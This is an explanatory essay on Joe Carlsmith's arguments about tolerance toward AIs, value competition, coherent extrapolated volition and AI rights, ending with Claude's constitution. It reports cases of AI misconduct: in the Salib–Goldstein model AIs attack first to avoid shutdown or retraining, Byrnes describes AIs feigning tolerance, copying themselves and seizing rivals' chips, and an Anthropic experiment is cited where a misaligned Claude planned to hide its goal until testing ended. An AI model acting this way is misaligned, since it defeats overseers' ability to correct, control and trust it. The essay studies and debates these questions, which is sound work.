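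The paperclip lovers are much worse trading partners, because they too want as much matter as they can get. A deal could still help if the same matter could serve both purposes. For instance, they might accept computers shaped like paperclips, on which happy minds could run. Without such overlap, a galaxy used for joy can't be used for paperclips, and someone with 1 per cent of the resources couldn't trade for much of the other 99. Moorhouse and MacAskill also see a danger in threats. If you care deeply about suffering, someone can threaten to create it unless you give them what they want, and such extortion could cancel the gains from trade or leave things worse than if nobody had bargained.

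### Where niceness runs out

In the case where the paperclip lovers own most of the future, Carlsmith stipulates that everyone else keeps a large and secure backyard. Property rights and democratic laws don't guarantee this. Carlsmith describes a roughly libertarian world, like the one in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where copies of human minds do the work. Every conscious agent there eventually dies, loses its property or gets outcompeted, all legally. A person might sell her land to pay for energy, then find that unconscious machines do her job for less. If this happens to everyone, love, joy and consciousness disappear.

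For this reason, Carlsmith thinks niceness and liberalism are not enough, at least in their minimal versions. He thinks a good future also needs agents who care about love, joy and beauty and have enough power to sustain these things. Respecting others' boundaries does not ensure that such agents keep any power.

Carlsmith returned to the problem in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, *Can goodness compete?*, and discussed it with Moorhouse in the ForeCast podcast episode *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*. Competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness. He compares the danger to a company that gives its staff only as much holiday as keeps them most productive, then abolishes holidays once it can build workers that need no rest. In a sufficiently competitive world, joy and consciousness might likewise disappear.

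Carlsmith expects human workers to lose out to AIs that do everything better, but human values might not lose out too. A parent who can't fight can still protect their children by hiring a security guard. Similarly, if people work out how to make AIs pursue the goals people choose, highly capable AIs could compete on behalf of human values. According to the "strategy-stealing assumption", which he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, those AIs would be at no disadvantage. They could gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximizer does, then use them to build something better than paperclips.

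### Locusts

The assumption fails if a rival's values themselves give it an advantage. Carlsmith's main example is what he calls "locust-like" values, held by agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Suppose that an agent arriving in a galaxy can burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Clippy wouldn't want to, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, and neither would people who want to live there. The locust would, so it would reach the next galaxy first.

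Ordinary wasteful competition is easier to fix, at least in theory. Two countries in an arms race would both rather spend the money on something else, so both gain from a treaty they can trust. A locust has no such reason to sign, because it wants the waste. Those with good values may have other handicaps, such as refusing to lie or steal, or needing to protect fragile human bodies. The most efficient political system might also depend on exploiting its workers, and anyone who cared about them would reject that system.

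One reader of the talk thought Carlsmith had exaggerated the threat, and estimated that leaving locusts entirely unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The reader put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, because targets are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources. Whoever arrives first can therefore hold a galaxy with a small part of that galaxy's resources, unless the attacker uses far more. The 20 per cent loss is roughly the chance that defence doesn't have the advantage, assuming locusts would then take nearly everything.

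That estimate shows how much depends on the physics of war. But strong defences protect locusts too. If they reach more galaxies first by burning the ones behind them, nobody can easily take the new ones back, and the 20 per cent doesn't seem to include that loss. The reader also allows that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. They separately give about a 40 per cent chance that some agent could trigger something like vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached.

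Carlsmith considers stopping such agents from arising, or keeping them from growing powerful enough to win. That could mean banning the creation of minds with locust-like values and limiting reproduction, military build-up or the settlement of space. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The controls might produce a tyranny, or a stagnant society that has stopped learning. They might also fail, because variation and selection go on at every level of a civilization, and some pessimists think only a "fractal totalitarianism" could suppress them everywhere.

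They also fit badly with what he said about the paperclip lovers. A locust that burns only its own galaxies has crossed nobody's boundary, so forbidding it to exist means using force against an agent because of its values. You could defend the ban as a rule about what anyone may create, like a state's ban on making dangerous viruses, but that argument gets weaker once the locust exists and wants to live.

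Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of such constraint, at least on locusts. Some people trust competition because it produced us, and he answers them with a story. A small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which creates a big fish, which eats the middle-sized fish. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still want the process to stop there.

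He is less sure how bad a world of locusts would be. To win, they would need superb spaceships and vast intelligence, and if any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective mind is conscious, their world would at least contain consciousness. He has also come to regret the word "locust", because it labels an agent a pest before anyone has tried to make a deal with it. Many agents might value growth for its own sake to some degree without being anyone's total enemy, and he wants any bargain over the future to include them wherever possible.

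## Whether AIs should have a say in the future

The paperclip lovers earned their influence over the future, but in the essay's last case, a team of programmers decides who gets influence. They have built a superintelligent AI, can make it pursue any goal, and must decide whose wishes it will serve. Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that they should not simply choose their own. Carlsmith treats the case as a thought experiment and sets aside whether anyone will ever face such a choice.

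### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and "extrapolating" for working that out. Extrapolating Fred's choice of box requires adding only one fact, the diamond's location. To work out what Fred would want a superintelligence to do, you would have to estimate what he would think after learning far more, reflecting for much longer, growing up further alongside other people, and becoming more like the person he wishes he were.

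Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to everyone alive, and the AI acts where their extrapolated wishes agree. In an example from Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI stops people from being turned into paperclips because nearly everyone would presumably still object, but it leaves pizza toppings alone because people may never agree about them. In the 2004 paper, the majority doesn't always prevail, since a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about.

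*Time to think about ASI constitutions* objects that CEV assumes a great deal about how far people's values would converge and is vague about implementation. Yudkowsky himself says on Arbital that CEV would be far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI. Carlsmith's argument instead addresses CEV's "extrapolation base", the set of agents whose idealized wishes count.

Fear of making a mistake doesn't explain why that set should include all of humanity. Yudkowsky suggests that if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Extrapolation guards against this, but the Greek programmers could have had that protection by extrapolating only themselves. His case for including everyone is instead that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and that they should act as they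 would want someone else in their position to act. He thinks that extrapolating only yourself and your friends makes you a jerk to everybody else. It also invites a fight, whereas "everyone alive" is an obvious choice for quarrelling parties to agree on.

One commenter on Arbital doubted that equal votes are the obvious choice. A rich person might want votes to reflect existing influence, and a parent of many children might want future generations to count. Equal votes would also take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

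### Why stop at humans?

Carlsmith asks us to suppose that, by the time the programmers decide, the world already contains many AIs that are at least as intelligent as humans and want very different things. These AIs are also moral patients, meaning that their treatment matters for their own sake. He thinks they plausibly belong in the extrapolation base. Excluding them because they aren't human is speciesism, and excluding them because their values would make the future worse by our standards relies on an argument that also excludes many humans, and eventually everyone except the programmers.

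Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving out other mammals strengthen the case for including AIs. On Arbital he says that including other mammals might make a mistake permanent, whereas if we leave them out and ought to include them, we will learn this from our own extrapolated volitions. He adds that their extrapolated wishes might be horrible. But he concedes that both reasons would equally justify the programmers in extrapolating only themselves, so he also argues that other mammals aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry if it ignores them. Carlsmith's AIs might be doing much of the project's work, and they could get angry. Yudkowsky also includes small children and remote tribes who have never heard of AI, partly because it would be unkind to ignore powerless people who will have to live in the resulting future. That reason seems to apply to an AI too weak to protest as well.

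Carlsmith's conclusion applies only to AIs that already share the world with us, and it allows for excluding them if there is a clear reason that isn't speciesist. It is not a reason to create such AIs. In 2008, Yudkowsky advised against creating them until we are much more prepared, and Carlsmith agrees but fears that we will need a better plan. Carlsmith also would not tolerate AIs that want to murder everyone, torture others in their backyards or own slaves who suffer.

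Those exclusions also apply to humans. Arbital considers the possibility that 90 per cent of humanity, fully extrapolated, would choose a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people. Yudkowsky suggests letting the combined volition of the project's contributors approve or veto the result. After a veto, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of them that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. The same test could exclude a dangerous AI without referring to its species.

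Even a few cruel agents could do great damage, depending on how the AI combines everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with an example. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents truly want everyone else to suffer, and that the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Everyone bargains over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one agent dictator. For the other 99 per cent, the lottery is worth

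0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would give up the entire future to avoid it. Yudkowsky concludes that bargaining shouldn't start from such a lottery. Cruel humans would create the same problem even without AIs, but we know much less about what AIs would want after reflection than about what humans would.

Tamsin Leake, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, proposes that each moral patient's share should depend on the influence it would have had if things had gone fairly. Clippy would get some paperclips, but fewer than it could get by killing people. The problem of mass-produced agents, which Tailcalled raises, would remain. Carlsmith admits that such details quickly get difficult, and he doesn't propose a scheme.

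### Whether AIs must be sentient

Many people think that only a sentient being, one with feelings or experiences, can be a moral patient. Carlsmith mostly assumes that the AIs are sentient, because Yudkowsky's story about agents competing for power is the same whether or not they are. But he is unusually open to tolerating and respecting AIs that aren't sentient.

Carlsmith doubts that our present concepts of sentience and consciousness can justify the moral importance people give them. They might turn out not to refer to anything real, like phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning things released. He also imagines aliens who declare that we aren't "schmonscious" because our minds lack some precise feature of theirs. We wouldn't want them to deny us respect on that ground. Norms of tolerance also developed partly to help agents cooperate, and you can cooperate with an agent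 whether or not it feels anything. Given this uncertainty, he would rather include too many beings than too few.

A commenter called Paradiddle replied that most of Carlsmith's discussion supports only a more familiar claim, that we should be cautious because we can't tell which AIs are sentient. Paradiddle found it hard to see how something that really had no experiences could be a moral patient. The point about cooperation does apply to such an AI, but it gives us a reason to keep our agreements with it rather than to care about it for its own sake. Carlsmith also limits his claim. When deciding what to create with his own resources, he would focus directly on consciousness, or whatever nearby thing matters. For deciding whom to respect, he tentatively offers criteria that he describes as hand-waving: agency, cognitive sophistication, and whether the agent would have been a good partner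 in other circumstances.

### Keeping options open

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised an objection that applies even if the AIs are sentient and peaceful. Suppose our descendants become superb philosophers and, after millions of years, discover which moral theory is right. By then they control only a small part of the universe, because earlier generations gave the rest to AIs with different values. If that was a moral catastrophe, they can't undo it. Humans can hand over power later, so Dai would have them keep it for now.

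Carlsmith replied that the programmers could say the same about the rest of humanity. They could wait to share power until they learned from their own extrapolated volition that sharing it was right, and they would be glad they had waited if it wasn't.

One of Carlsmith's footnotes suggests why waiting can be wrong. If you stop to ask a genie what to do while your mother is drowning, it may tell you, too late, that you should have saved her. People who take over the world to find out whether doing so is right may likewise learn that it was wrong. Humans who exclude AIs during a very long period of reflection take a similar risk, especially if they own those AIs in the meantime.

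Dai answered that the two cases differ in two ways. First, other people won't trust a small group to stay uncorrupted by power, so programmers who refuse to share it will start conflicts. CEV partly avoids this by not taking power away from people, whereas he understood Carlsmith to be proposing to give AIs more power than they already have. Second, the programmers shouldn't trust themselves, because individuals and small groups who try to solve morality alone often become wildly overconfident or get stuck. Dai thinks that arguably only humanity as a whole has shown it can keep making progress in philosophy.

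The point about conflict depends on how much power the AIs already have. If they run much of the economy and can resist, excluding them could start a conflict too. Dai's other point is harder to answer. When the commenter mishka asked why humans would be more likely than AIs to find the right moral theory, Dai, writing in 2024, cited humanity's record and said that AI seemed better at advancing technology than philosophy. He said he would reconsider if the evidence changed and he could be sure that an AI was reasoning well rather than just persuading him. But he added that morality may be partly subjective, in which case an AI could reason perfectly and still reach conclusions that are wrong for us.

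Both sides have reason to fear value lock-in. Dai worries that one generation will give away control of the future, or fix its present idea of what is right, before anyone understands the question. But a decision made only by humans could also be permanent, and if most people wanted artificial slaves, those AIs would have no vote against it. One compromise would give AIs limited rights that humans could later withdraw, but an AI's decision about whether to cooperate could then depend on how likely humans are to withdraw them.

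### When tolerance pays

Carlsmith also defends tolerance on practical grounds. Secure boundaries free up resources that people would otherwise use for conflict, and free societies attract talent. He thinks this helps explain why so many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis. These benefits mostly arise between agents of roughly comparable power, and Yudkowsky expects either AIs or humans to end up with all the power. Carlsmith thinks there may be crucial stages before then when neither side can count on winning. He wants AIs to have a reason, in advance, to help build a future in which they have a fair place.

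The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein offer a model of such a stage. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Their concern is human safety, so it makes no difference to the argument whether the AIs are conscious. They consider AIs that could seriously threaten humanity but might lose a war. By default, a company will shut down or retrain an AI that pursues goals of its own, and an AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. They use these illustrative payoffs:

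| | AIs attack | AIs keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans keep the peace** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking gets it 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side also attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace, which would have given them 3,000 each.

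A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because the winner could destroy the courts that enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking alone, so keeping the peace becomes the best response to a peaceful opponent. Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

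The more valuable trade is, the less confidence each side needs that the other will be peaceful. With peace worth 5,001, a side does better by being peaceful only if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the other side will be too. With peace worth 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough. Trade therefore offers much safety only if it is worth a good deal more than conquest.

Trade also has to last. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means giving later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But with their own numbers, discounting could make attacking the better choice however many trades are possible. If each trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the expected total is only 3 × 1,000 = 3,000, which is less than a lone attack yields. An AI that expects its owner to replace it soon might reason this way, as might humans who expect AIs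 to outgrow them.

Being kind to AIs isn't enough in this model. Humans lose whatever AIs gain from a right not to be deleted, so the AIs will doubt that humans intend to honour it. Contracts benefit both sides, so both have a reason to keep the system going. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs become dangerous, so that humans show good intentions by giving something up. They say that if an AI did something terrifying, people would simply override those rights. That should reassure Dai, but an AI would find the rights less reassuring if people could easily override them.

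Salib and Goldstein's proposal gives AIs much less than a share in CEV. They take no firm position on political rights, and they think rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction would make humans less safe. Still, the paperclip lovers came to own most of the future largely through trade and property.

An AI that was better than humans at everything might still trade with them, because it could leave them the less valuable work and spend its own time on the rest. It would lose that reason if keeping humans alive used energy that it valued more than their labour. If it also could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way," whether or not it has rights. Rights might help a weaker AI grow rich enough to reach that point, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and require them to disclose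 how they use their computing power.

### Copies, enforcers and feigned tolerance

Commenting on Carlsmith's essay, Steven Byrnes gives several reasons why cooperation might stop being worthwhile, though he takes no firm position. Attack may become easier than defence, for instance if tiny robots that ignore boundaries are simpler to build than ones that respect or protect them. A human who wants allies has to win them over or share the gains, whereas an AI can make more copies of itself, perhaps on chips it has taken from rivals. Humans can also trust each other partly because few people can act friendly for years and then turn on their allies. Most people have real social feelings, and those who lack them tend to be impulsive, but an AI could be both ruthless and patient.

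AIs might be able to inspect each other's code instead of relying on trust, but Byrnes wonders how one AI could prove that the code it shows another is the code it runs. The researcher Carl Shulman answered that the two could openly build a third AI from scratch to carry out their deal, and take turns handing over their resources to it in small amounts. The third AI could also check each one's secrets without revealing them to the other. Dai traces this idea to Tim Freeman. It would work best between agents that can both understand the third AI's design. Humans might need help from AIs they already trusted, and without that help they could be left out of a pact between AIs.

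Seth Herd, another commenter, shares Carlsmith's wish to be tolerant but asks how we would know that AIs will tolerate us in return. They might change their minds once they have power, or they might have been lying all along. He thinks that tolerance would get us killed in many situations where others don't return it. Carlsmith's paperclip lovers avoid this problem only because Carlsmith stipulates that they will always respect the law. But Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned during testing that it should hide its true goal until it had passed. A long record of honest trading wouldn't prove that an AI is trustworthy, because a patient deceiver would build up the same record. The risk of deception is a strong reason to keep inspecting AIs and to limit what any of them could seize, but a weaker reason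 to deny them any rights, since that would give honest AIs a motive to resist too.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic faces a practical version of these questions in deciding what character to give Claude, though in this case the AI has to tolerate people whose values differ from its own. In January 2026 the company published a constitution, which Carlsmith helped write, describing the values it wants Claude to have. The constitution's guidance on pluralism is that Claude should be a presence that people of many traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. Claude should help people on their own terms, respect existing boundaries and institutions, and be wary of making the world more uniform.

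The constitution treats Claude's moral status as a serious and unresolved question. Anthropic has committed to preserving each deployed model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), except in extreme cases, and to interviewing models before retiring them. Anthropic doesn't offer models property or a vote.

During the current period of AI development, the constitution generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of Claude's other values, including its broader ethics. Claude may object to something it thinks is wrong and refuse to take part, but it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to resist correction or shutdown. The constitution's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. Anthropic expects to give AIs more autonomy as trust grows. It considers giving them high-stakes power that nobody could take back a much bigger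 step, which it wants to avoid for now wherever possible.
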